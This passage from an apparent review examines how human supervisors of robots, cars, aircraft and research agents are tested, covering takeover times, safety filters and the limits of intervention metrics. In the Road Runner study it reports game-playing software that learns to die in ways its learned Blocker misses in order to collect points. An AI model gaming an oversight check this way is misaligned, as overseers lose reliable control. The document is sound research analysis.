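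The fleet benchmark comes closest to a comparison with real people. Hoque and colleagues repeated their experiment with four real robot arms that pushed a small cube to a target, and two of the researchers served as the supervisors. C.U.R. again did best on completed tasks, resets, idle time and return on human effort, but only by a small margin. The researchers suggest that one reason is that people vary in what they do. A person may push the cube from either of two sides if both work equally well, and a robot that learns from such examples becomes uncertain about which side to choose and asks for help it doesn't need. Simulated supervisors don't cause this problem because they always do the same thing in the same situation. The researchers also blame the difficulty of predicting failures from camera images, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Still, it shows how a rule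 for calling supervisors could depend on the unrealistic consistency of simulated ones.

For safe control, the most serious omission is response time. Suppose two safety filters both call a supervisor before a collision. Filter E calls her 4 seconds before the last moment she could prevent it, and Filter L calls her 1.5 seconds before that moment. A simulated supervisor who responds instantly prevents every collision with either filter, so the benchmark would rank Filter E below Filter L if Filter E also causes more false alarms. If the supervisor instead has the latencies from the previous section, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5, and notices every call, she prevents 83% of the collisions with Filter E and 15% with Filter L.

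Researchers could easily add such delays to a script, but choosing a random delay for each request would still make the system look safer than it is. Real supervisors get tired, look away or leave the room, so their slow responses come in clusters. Suppose 10% of responses are too late. If each delay is independent, the chance that three robots in a row all get help too late is 1 in 1,000. If the responses are late because the supervisor is away from her screen for 10% of the shift, and the three requests come within a few seconds of each other, the chance is close to 1 in 10. Both scripts have the same average latency and share of late responses, and only measurements of real supervisors can show which is more realistic.

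## Trials with a few human supervisors

Most evidence about real supervisors of learning machines comes from small trials, in which a few people help a robot or a program for some hours. The researchers usually want to show that their new method needs less human help than older ones. Such a trial can show that an arrangement is workable and compare methods on the same equipment. Whether the numbers apply to other supervisors depends on who took part and what the researchers counted.

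### Two researchers and three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing software without any catastrophes. Software that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Here, a person watched every frame, blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The software also received a penalty for choosing the blocked action. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training. Two of the paper's authors acted as supervisors.

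Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, players must not shoot their own barriers, and in Road Runner they must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction could prevent each of these catastrophes, so the supervisors needed no skill at the games. The researchers also slowed the games down for the supervisors, which largely removed response latency as a cause of failure.

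Without oversight, the software caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight eliminated them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the software still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked with other learning programs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't prevent every death.

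Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easy to collect. The software could therefore gain points from any kind of death that the Blocker failed to recognise. An early Blocker kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training, when the software learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. If the wrong labels were the cause, a few errors had increased the death rate twentyfold, even though the supervisors had designed the test themselves and were watching a slowed-down game.

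The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. The software never stopped causing catastrophes, apparently because it forgot how bad they were and had to relearn this. With blocking, the software still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes after it had mastered Pong. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and the random choice of actions. Such software therefore needs a safeguard for as long as it keeps learning.

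A person can't stay that long, and Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of training a replacement:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}} = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

The supervisor's total time, $C$, is the time per label, $t_{\text{human}}$, times the number of labels, $N_{\text{all}}$. $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs, $N_{\text{cat}}$, times the number of observations per catastrophe example, $\rho$. In Pong, the supervisor needed 0.8 seconds per label, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophe examples were enough, so the total time was about 4.4 hours.

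Once the software had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes would take about 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and deadly ledges, the paper's estimate is at least a year. Supervision thus takes longer per useful example as the software improves. One of the paper's remedies is to call the person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations, but then the algorithm that makes the calls must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

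### Ten people and three simulated robots

ThriftyDAgger, the source of the burden formula discussed earlier, is designed to call the person only when necessary. Hoque and colleagues tested it with ten participants aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics or AI. Each supervised three simulated robot arms that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Participants made one complete practice attempt and spent a few more minutes with a second interface.

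Every participant tried four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. With HG-DAgger, the participant watched all three robots and decided when to take over. With the other three methods, the robots called for help with a chime, and the participant played a card-matching memory game between calls. SafeDAgger calls for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger uses a similar rule but hands control back later, so that it interrupts less often. ThriftyDAgger calls for help in unfamiliar or risky situations.

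| Method | Takeovers | Steps steered by the person | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants completed 80% more robot tasks and found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. The gain in robot tasks is about twice the spread between participants, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in steering between ThriftyDAgger (179 steps) and HG-DAgger (198 steps) is much less certain, because participants varied by more than 30 steps. Even with ThriftyDAgger, the three robots took up half of each participant's time steps, so one person probably couldn't have managed more than five or six of them.

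The card game is a second task of the kind described earlier. Participants found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger because they had more time for the game and found pairs faster. ThriftyDAgger left them about 260 seconds for cards, 34% more than the 194 or so that LazyDAgger left. They also found pairs about 18% faster, perhaps because ThriftyDAgger interrupted them less often.

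The ratings are less favourable to ThriftyDAgger. After trying all four methods, participants rated each for mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger received similar ratings, and both did better than SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants disliked SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions and found it cumbersome to watch three robots at once with HG-DAgger. The ratings suggest that participants prefer infrequent calls, but not that ThriftyDAgger is easier to work with than LazyDAgger.

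The main limitation for safety is that the simulator stops while it waits for the person to press a key. A participant who spends ten seconds working out what a robot is doing loses ten seconds of time for the card game, but the ring doesn't fall in the meantime. The study also reports that each robot stood idle for 26 time steps with ThriftyDAgger and 37 with LazyDAgger. Because simulated time stops, these figures mostly reflect time spent waiting while the person helped other robots, rather than slow responses.

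In a separate experiment in the same paper, which method required less of the supervisor depended on the measure. While training a single robot for 10,000 steps, a person took over 84 times with ThriftyDAgger and 124 times with HG-DAgger. But ThriftyDAgger returned control much later, so the person steered for 4,153 steps, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger. The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger then succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the robot trained with HG-DAgger. Better-timed requests may have contributed, but the ThriftyDAgger robot also had far more human steering to learn from. HG-DAgger, however, required the supervisor to watch all 10,000 steps.

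### Students in a driving simulator

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan paid college students to help train a simulated car by keyboard. The students knew little or nothing about the driving simulator. To make supervision difficult, the researchers added random control delays and sometimes sped up the simulation.

In the AGSA method, a separate program decides when to call the person. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, then judges whether the call was justified and whether this correction was better than the previous one. The calling program learns from both judgments. The car learns only to avoid whatever leads to a call, and doesn't copy the person's driving, which may be poor.

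The comparison includes two methods in which the person watches and decides when to take over (PVP and RLIF), and an older one in which software calls for help (Failure Detection). Each figure for steps, safety cost and test success averages three training runs of 20,000 steps:

| Method | Steps that occupied the person | Safety cost in training | Success in tests | Concentration (out of 5) | Stress (out of 5) |
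|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Failure Detection | 9,400 | 66 | 0% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Unlike most robotics papers, this one counts the time a person spends watching as well as steering. AGSA occupied the person for 40% of the steps, Failure Detection for 47%, and PVP and RLIF for 100%, so most of the reduction comes from letting software decide when to call the person. Participants' ratings of the concentration required show the same pattern. They fell by 2.7 points from RLIF to Failure Detection and by only another 0.4 from Failure Detection to AGSA, less than the spread among participants. AGSA's advantage is clearer in how well the car drove afterwards.

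The safety cost rises when the car hits something or leaves the road. A person watched every step with PVP and RLIF, but the safety cost was still higher than with AGSA. It is unclear from the totals whether participants overlooked the hazards or reacted too late, though late reactions are plausible given the artificial delays. In tests without a person, AGSA's car had a higher safety cost per drive than the car from Failure Detection (5.8 versus 1.9), partly because it got much further and so had more chances to crash or leave the road.

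Sessions lasted at most 30 minutes, with at least three hours of rest afterwards. Xue and colleagues motivate their method partly by the fact that supervisors get tired, but sessions this short hardly test fatigue.

### A robot arm that corrects itself

Much recent work on real robots builds on HiL-SERL, a method in which a robot learns by trial and error while an operator watches and corrects it. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, adds software that takes over many of these corrections. It estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed, as a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1. From the changes in this estimate, $\Delta V$, it calculates

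$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

$R_t$ rises when progress over the last eight steps falls short of 0.005 per step, with recent steps counting more. A neural network learns to predict $R_t$. When the resulting score crosses a threshold, the software finds the most similar situation in a memory of earlier attempts and steers the robot toward a later state where it was closer to success.

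The researchers tested the method on five tasks with one robot arm: picking up an eggplant from among other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The operator's share of steps fell from 34.3% with HiL-SERL to 14.6%, a reduction of 57%. The trained robot succeeded in 88 of 100 test attempts, compared with 81 for HiL-SERL. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 8.6%, but a difference of seven attempts could easily be due to chance.

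The 57% is a limited measure of safety because the formula detects a lack of progress. A robot progressing quickly toward damaging something may not trigger it. The paper leaves unsafe situations to the operator, who can take over at any time, so someone still has to watch. The method therefore mainly saves corrections for robots that are stuck. The intervention rate also covers only the training runs, not the earlier attempts whose recordings the software depends on.

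Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, reduces human control much further. A scheduler chooses between the robot's learned policy, a controller that steers back toward a recorded demonstration, and a program that specifies movements for the task. It periodically withholds the controller and the program to check how well the robot does alone. Across five tasks, two of them new, the operator controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.0% for HiL-SERL and 18.8% for the June method. The success rate in tests was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for each of the other two methods.

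However, the intervention rate is 56% if it includes automated assistance. Machines made nearly all of these interventions on the learning robot, and the 0.77% reflects only how much a person steered. On the ring-transfer task, the robot received less help over time. The learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The robot's success depended heavily on the explicit program. Without it, the robot learned neither ring transfer nor towel folding, the same result as with no assistance. When the researchers replaced the scheduler's learned choices with random ones at fixed probabilities, success fell only from 88% to 75% on ring transfer and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Some of the operator's work may therefore have moved to whoever prepares the program for each task, and the intervention rate doesn't include that work.

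The share of steps under human control doesn't include time spent watching. Ring transfer took 131 minutes of training with 0.30% of steps under human control, or roughly 24 seconds of steering. An operator who had to be ready to take over throughout would have been occupied for more than two hours. According to the paper, most takeovers happened early in training, when the robot could still enter unsafe states. If that pattern is reliable, an operator might be able to leave later on, but the trial doesn't test this.

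The two papers come from the same university and use the same model of arm, and three tasks have the same names. Their intervention rates for the same methods nevertheless differ:

| Share of steps under human control | HiL-SERL, June | HiL-SERL, October | UniIntervene, June | UniIntervene, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 30.2% | 39.7% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Whiteboard wiping | 30.5% | 63.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
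| Towel folding | 49.8% | 76.6% | 24.1% | 32.3% |

For whiteboard wiping, HiL-SERL's rate doubled while UniIntervene's stayed the same, so UniIntervene's advantage grew from 64% to 83%. The later paper doesn't explain the change. Perhaps the researchers repeated the HiL-SERL runs with other settings or another operator and reused some of the older UniIntervene results.

### Research agents that ask a person

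Software agents can request human help in much the same way. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard for agents that search the web and write reports. The guard checks the user's question, the research plan, each source and the finished report. The most severe problems stop the process, and milder ones lead to a revision. If the guard's confidence in a judgment falls below a threshold, it refers the judgment to a person, who can accept it, rewrite the content, mark the content as safe or unsafe, or look at similar cases.

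This arrangement sends the person cases in which the guard has low confidence, but it does not catch confident mistakes. Suppose a guard makes 1,000 judgments, 40 of them wrong, and refers 100 to a reviewer, including 15 of the wrong ones. A perfect reviewer would correct those 15 but never see the other 25. How much safety a reviewer adds therefore depends on how well the guard's confidence tracks its errors, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

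The number of requests also depends on what the person has just done. The confidence threshold for review is 0.5 in the standard mode and 0.7 or 0.8 in stricter modes. Overriding, editing or merely confirming a judgment can trigger a stricter mode. A judgment with a confidence of 0.6 would normally pass without review, but after such an answer it may go to the person. This makes sense if the first request was a sign of a difficult topic. It also causes requests to cluster, so two reviewers who start with the same workload may soon have different ones.

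Huang and colleagues evaluate the guard on 828 queries, including harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. They report a 16.53% improvement in the rate of successful defence, with 6% of harmless requests refused. These figures measure how well the system filters content. A study comparing reviewers would also need to record which wrong judgments they corrected and which correct ones they overturned, as HAS-Bench does with rescued and broken tasks.

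### What the trials report about the people

The trials with learning games, robots and cars differ widely in who supervised and what counts as an intervention. The table covers their main results:

| Study | Supervisors | What counts as an intervention | Response latency | Workload | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Two of the authors | An action that the person blocks | No, slowed-down game | Hours and time per label | No |
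| Hoque and colleagues, user study | Ten people after brief practice | A takeover, at the robot's request or the person's initiative | No, simulator waits | Card game, two ratings, steering time | Idle time only |
| Xue and colleagues | College students new to the simulator | A period of human driving, with watching included in the time | No | Steps occupied, two ratings | No |
| *UniIntervene* | Not described | A step under human control | No | Share of steps only | Two examples |
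| *UniIntervene++* | Not described | A step under human control, with automated help reported separately | No | Share of steps only | One example |

The missing descriptions matter because operators differ so much. In the mug-hanging experiment, the highest intervention rate among the three operators was about twice the lowest, almost as large a ratio as the one between HiL-SERL and UniIntervene. If different people supervised different methods, part of the measured difference between methods could come from the people. The comparison would not have this bias if one operator supervised every method, but the result might not hold for other operators.

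An operator's expectations can also affect the result. Someone who knows that the new method can free a stuck robot may reasonably wait a few seconds longer before taking over. The intervention rate then falls even if the robot is no better at freeing itself. The risk is greatest when the operator helped develop the method. Researchers could reduce it by recruiting outsiders and not telling them which method is running, although the operators may easily recognise automated corrections.

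A low intervention rate doesn't show how many hazards the supervisor missed. None of these trials tested the supervisor with seeded failures that had known start times, so they provide no hit rate and no latency from the start of a hazard. Latency from a request for help would have been easier to measure. ThriftyDAgger's participants heard a chime whenever a robot needed them, and the software could have logged the time until their first key press. With about eight takeovers per participant, this would have produced about 80 latencies for ThriftyDAgger, enough for a rough median but too few to show how often a supervisor responds dangerously late.

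## Operator experiments in simulators

Operator experiments study the people themselves, whereas the trials with learning robots used people to test a method. Researchers assign participants to conditions, decide when a hazard appears, and recruit enough people for statistical analysis. In a simulator, the same van can back out in front of every participant at the same point in the trial. Nobody gets hurt if a participant responds too late, but participants know this, which is a drawback.

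### How long drivers need to take over

The best-studied case is the partly automated car that hands control back to its driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined mean takeover times from 129 studies of cars that could at least steer and control their speed at the same time (level 2 or higher on the scale of the engineering body SAE). The results varied widely. In the review cited earlier, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s, a typical motorway speed, a car covers 21 m in the shorter time and almost 600 m in the longer one.

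Some of this spread comes from different definitions of takeover time. One of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues used reduces this problem by comparing conditions within the same study. All three methods pointed to the same influences. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the mean takeover time is shorter if

- the situation is more urgent
- the driver isn't holding a device such as a phone
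- the driver isn't doing another task that requires looking at something
- the driver has already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- the request comes as a sound or vibration, rather than only as a visual signal or not at all.

Age had no consistent effect.

Most of these influences are easy to explain. A driver has to put the phone down before taking the wheel, and someone who is reading may not see a warning light. Drivers also respond faster when they have less time, so the short takeover times in an experiment with a short time budget can be mistaken for good performance. Suppose drivers in one experiment have 3 seconds and a median takeover time of 2 seconds, while drivers in another have 8 seconds and a median of 3.5. With the log-spread of 0.5 used earlier, 21% of the first group respond too late, compared with 5% of the second.

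Zhang and colleagues suggest that future research should separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A driver who has 8 seconds to take over may finish reading a sentence first, in which case her takeover time doesn't show how fast she could be in an emergency. The same probably applies to supervisors of delivery robots, who may respond more slowly to a robot stopped safely beside a wall than to one in the middle of a crossing. An average over both kinds of request would not represent the response time for either.

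Researchers can save money by presenting several hazards to each participant, but the later responses then come from people who have just practised. The owner of a real car may not have had to take over for months. The first takeover in a session is the closest to this situation, but each participant provides only one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to make takeover times more variable too, which makes late responses more common than the change in the mean suggests. In a hypothetical example, drivers have 6 seconds to respond, their median takeover time is 2.5 seconds, and 4% respond too late. If holding a phone added exactly 1 second to every driver's time, 8% would be too late. If it instead increased every time by the same percentage, and the median still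 rose by 1 second, 14% would be too late.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Suppose two drivers are approaching a broken-down lorry. One turns the wheel after 1.5 seconds, moves into the next lane without looking and forces another car to brake hard. The other takes 3 seconds because she checks her mirror first, then stops smoothly behind the lorry. The first driver did better by the usual definitions of takeover time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis, which they co-wrote, covers takeover time and not takeover quality. They add that it uses means, so individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

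Researchers can measure the quality of a takeover by recording the car's maximum acceleration afterward, or how close it comes to other vehicles. Fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation all affect how well people control the car after a takeover. There is weaker evidence that they affect takeover time, so a drunk driver could score well in an experiment that measures only time.

### Attention while the automation works

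A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem. Without one, the driver has to notice the problem, which is harder for someone who has stopped watching the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, compares adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed but leaves the driver to attend to the road, with highly automated driving, which lets the driver turn to other tasks. It reports that drivers who did other things had poorer situation awareness with either system than in manual driving.

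Findings on workload are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that partial automation led to suboptimal workload in some earlier studies, while in others workload was similar to that of manual driving. Results also differ on how much more drivers look away from the road.

Even operators who keep watching may detect fewer hazards as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It can have two causes, which the signal detection measures described earlier can separate. Suppose that Ana, the supervisor who caught 90% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 10%, catches only 75% after two hours. If her false-alarm rate is still 10%, her sensitivity $d'$ has fallen from 2.56 to 1.96, so she has become worse at telling hazards from harmless events. If her false-alarm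 rate has fallen to 3%, $d'$ is still 2.56, so she recognises hazards as well as before but waits for more evidence, perhaps because she has seen hardly any in two hours. A break might help in the first case, while adding an occasional hazard might work better in the second.

Measuring such a decline requires long sessions and an analysis of how results change over time, and the experiments on safeguards described below have neither. The racing drivers had assistance for ten minutes, and the control-room participants finished their scenarios in about an hour. In the aircraft study, each participant completed eight scenarios in a session of about two and a half hours. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios so that fatigue and learning would affect all conditions equally. Varying the order is good practice for comparing safeguards, but it averages out the decline that someone planning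 supervisors' shifts would want to know about.

### Better routine work, worse failures

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to study how the degree of automation affects people. The degree rises when the machine takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. For the sidewalk robot, software that highlights the van on the supervisor's screen has a low degree of automation, software that recommends braking has a higher one, and software that brakes by itself has a higher one still. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed.

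Whether this makes more automation a bad idea depends on how often it fails. Consider two invented systems:

| Share of hazards that end in an accident | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| When the automation works | 3% | 1% |
| When the automation fails | 20% | 60% |

If the automation fails in 1% of hazards, the more automated system has half as many accidents overall (1.6% versus 3.2%). If it fails in 10%, the more automated system has about one and a half times as many (6.9% versus 4.7%). The accident rates are equal when the automation fails in just under 5% of hazards. An experiment in which it fails in 10%, perhaps to save time, would therefore favour the wrong system for a street where it fails in 1%. Frequent failures may also bias the experiment in the opposite direction, because participants who have seen several will probably watch more closely, and the experiment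 would then understate how badly people respond to a rare one.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Kaber worries that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent trends, and questions how useful the concept is for design. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria of the meta-analysis reasonable but doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather build design principles from observation than deduce performance from a general model. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simpler or more elaborate versions can answer some of Kaber's concerns.

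The objection is strongest for places such as power plants, where many automated systems interact. Supervising four independent delivery robots is closer to a laboratory task. The average over 18 experiments is a good reason to test each new safeguard with the automation switched off or giving wrong output, since a test of routine operation would show only the benefits. But even for tasks close to those in the laboratory, the average doesn't establish that every additional piece of automation makes failures worse.

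### Two safety filters and 83 racing drivers

The racing experiment by Oh and colleagues is unusual because it compares two safeguards that use the same information about danger. In the experiment, 83 unpaid participants from a university used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit, with one opponent car on the track. The researchers formed three groups with similar driving experience. 29 participants drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-moment switch, and 25 without a filter.

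All participants drove for five minutes without assistance, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five minutes without assistance. Before the second session, the researchers told them only that they might receive help from an AI system. The group without a filter therefore also served as a placebo group, and its members later rated the trustworthiness and competence of an assistant although they had not had one.

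Both filters use the same neural network, which took more than three weeks to train in the simulator. It estimates $Q(x,u)$, the smallest safety margin the car will have if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and does its best from then on. The value $V(x)$ is the highest $Q$ that any action can achieve. The switch takes over when $V$ reaches zero, whereas the smooth filter looks for the input closest to the driver's own that satisfies

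$$Q(x,u) \geq 0.7\, V(x)$$

This is a barrier condition like the one described earlier, with $\alpha = 0.3$, but it works without a model of the car. Searching over all possible inputs was not safe enough because the network's estimates are imperfect, so the software considers only 2,000 mixtures of the driver's input and the fallback's. As a result, a driver whose only error is braking too late may also get a small steering correction.

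Oh and colleagues chose the factor of 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They later ran ten versions with different factors, using a driving program in place of people. Higher factors made the ride smoother but changed the driver's input more. A factor of 0.7 gave the best combined score, though this score gives equal weight to changes in input and two measures of smoothness.

The smooth filter significantly reduced off-track incidents and total failures per minute compared with driving without a filter, but not collisions. None of the safety differences between the two filters were significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter is at least as robust as the switch, but this doesn't follow from the lack of a significant difference. If one filter had 6 collisions and the other had 10 over the same exposure, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about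 0.2 to 1.8, so the first filter could plausibly cause anywhere from a fifth as many collisions as the second to almost twice as many.

The researchers offer two explanations for the result on collisions. In training, they didn't treat the opponent as an adversary, because a filter prepared for deliberate side-swipes would make overtaking impossible. Participants also tried to overtake in unsuitable places and then often went off the track without hitting the other car, which may have kept collisions low even without a filter.

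The earlier calculation, which found that both filters changed about the same total amount of input, assumed that the average changes (0.184 for the smooth filter and 0.305 for the switch) cover only moments when a filter was active. But the charts of these changes include moments without any intervention, and the averages may too. If so, the smooth filter changed 40% less input in total, leaving more to the driver. Since it was active 30.3% of the time and the switch 19.7%, their average changes while active would be 0.61 and 1.55. Under either assumption, the smooth filter's corrections were smaller on average.

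Drivers' ratings fit this pattern. Besides feeling more in control, those with the smooth filter reported a significantly smoother ride than those with the switch. On both questions, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of drivers without a filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers rated the switch as significantly less predictable than the placebo group rated its imaginary assistant, but this finding is weak because the two questions about predictability probably didn't measure the same thing (Cronbach's alpha was only 0.175).

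The third session tested for over-reliance. Drivers without a filter kept improving their average lap times, whereas both filter groups were fastest with assistance and slowed down once it was removed, though none of these differences were significant. Oh and colleagues read this as a possible sign of over-reliance. Practice could also explain it, because by the start of the third session the group without a filter had driven unassisted for 15 minutes and the other two groups for only 5. Lap times are also an indirect measure of the risk, and failures per minute in the third session would be more relevant to safety.

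The experiment measures the filter's interventions on the driver in unusual detail, but it reports no response latencies or workload ratings. Failure recovery is automatic, so when the car leaves the track or hits the opponent, the software puts it back on the track at a standstill.

### A filter behind a blended command

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied a remotely operated robot arm. In some conditions, software helped to steer by blending the operator's target position $x_h$ with its own target $x_r$:

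$$x = (1-w)\,x_h + w\,x_r$$

Here $w$ is the machine's share, between 0 and 1, which falls as the two targets move apart. Blending can combine two safe routes into a dangerous one. If the operator steers to the left of a post and the software steers to the right, the average leads straight into the post. The safety filter therefore runs after the blending.

Ten participants in virtual reality used a simulated arm to put three cubes into a basket in a cluttered space. They tried six set-ups in random order, with five attempts at each. Blending was on or off, and the software ignored obstacles, weighed a penalty for proximity to them against its other goals, or enforced a barrier function as a strict constraint.

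In runs without an operator, the arm spent less time in contact with obstacles with the barrier function than with the penalty, and the contacts were shallower. The barrier function didn't prevent contact completely because the software checks the barrier condition only at discrete steps and approximates the geometry between steps. When the obstacles moved, the average number of collisions was a little higher with the barrier function than with the penalty (2.05 versus 1.55), although the number varied greatly from run to run.

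With human operators, most set-ups had a success rate of around 80%. Blending without the barrier function tended to increase collisions, and adding the barrier function reduced them. Collisions were fewest with the barrier function and no blending. The steering help from blending may therefore have added a risk that the barrier function only partly removed.

These are trends in a small sample. Guler and colleagues found no significant pairwise differences in ratings or success rates, and they don't claim any for collisions. They word the abstract more firmly, reporting higher perceived safety and trust. Comparing six set-ups means testing 15 pairs, so with ten participants only very large differences could be significant. The rankings are more informative than the averages because participants were divided. Some preferred to work without any assistance or obstacle avoidance, and others preferred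 blending with the barrier function. Giving every operator the set-up with the best average score could therefore leave many of them dissatisfied.

The rules for ending an attempt also affected the results. An attempt failed if it took longer than three minutes or involved more than five collisions, which limited how many collisions the worst attempts could record. Completion times cover only successful attempts, so blending with the penalty looked fast even though operators failed more often with it.

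Guler and colleagues measured workload with a modified NASA-TLX but did not report an intervention rate or response latencies. They plan to record how long the arm stays in contact with an obstacle, which would be a simple measure of recovery.

### Passengers who direct an AI pilot

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, put people with little or no flying experience in the cabin of a simulated military aircraft. An AI pilot flew the aircraft while the participant surveyed enemy ships and could change the route by clicking on a map. The analysis covers 27 participants, each of whom completed eight scenarios. They worked with four modes of the AI pilot, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones:

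| Mode | Who decides on the route |
|---|---|
| Waypoint | The AI pilot flies a search pattern, and the person can override it at any time |
| Collaborative | The person can request a change, and the AI pilot can refuse |
| Collision avoidance | The person can set a destination, and the AI pilot avoids the ships' weapon range on the way |
| Search optimisation | The AI pilot suggests a better pattern on request, and the person accepts or rejects it or sets another destination |

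The collision avoidance mode uses a barrier function for each ship. If ship $j$ is at position $z_j$ and its weapons reach a distance $D_j$, the function for an aircraft at position $x$ is

$$h_j(x) = \lVert x - z_j \rVert^2 - D_j^2$$

Each $h_j$ is positive outside the weapon range and negative inside it. The filter applies the barrier condition described earlier to every $h_j$. This guarantees safety only while some movement satisfies all the conditions at once, which could be difficult with 20 moving ships.

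On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the scenarios with more ships 9.9 points higher for mental demand, 11.5 for effort and 13.1 for frustration. Missions also took longer, and the aircraft suffered more damage. Heart rate variability showed no clear relationship with the number of ships, another case in which body signals did not match ratings. The share of correct answers to questions about the situation fell from 79% to 61%. Part of this drop may be due to the questions themselves. Participants answered only one after each scenario, and some questions were about the number of ships of a certain kind, which is harder to remember when there are twice as many ships.

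The AI pilot's mode had a smaller effect on workload. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only frustration and self-rated performance differed significantly between modes. The collaborative mode was the most frustrating, which participants mainly attributed to the AI pilot refusing requests without explaining why. They also clicked on the map most often in this mode, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Some of these clicks may have been repeated requests after a refusal, in which case a higher intervention count would indicate that the person had less control over the aircraft.

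The performance ratings are hard to interpret. The collaborative mode has the highest ratings in the results, but Agbeyibor and colleagues later treat those ratings as support for their prediction that such a mode lowers perceived performance. People easily misread the direction of the scale, which might explain the contradiction.

Situation awareness was highest in the collaborative mode when there were few ships and in the search optimisation mode when there were many. In the search optimisation mode, participants had to evaluate the AI pilot's suggestions before accepting them, which may have kept them involved. This complicates the general trend that Onnasch and colleagues found, since awareness was better in one of the more capable modes when participants were busiest.

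The experiment doesn't establish whether the barrier function makes the flight safer, because Agbeyibor and colleagues compare damage between few and many ships, not between modes. In interviews afterwards, participants said they trusted an aircraft more if it took care of avoiding damage, but this doesn't show whether the damage was lower. The study also omits response latency, and its scenarios contain no seeded failures of the AI pilot, so it can't measure recovery from one.

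### Alarms and advice in a control room

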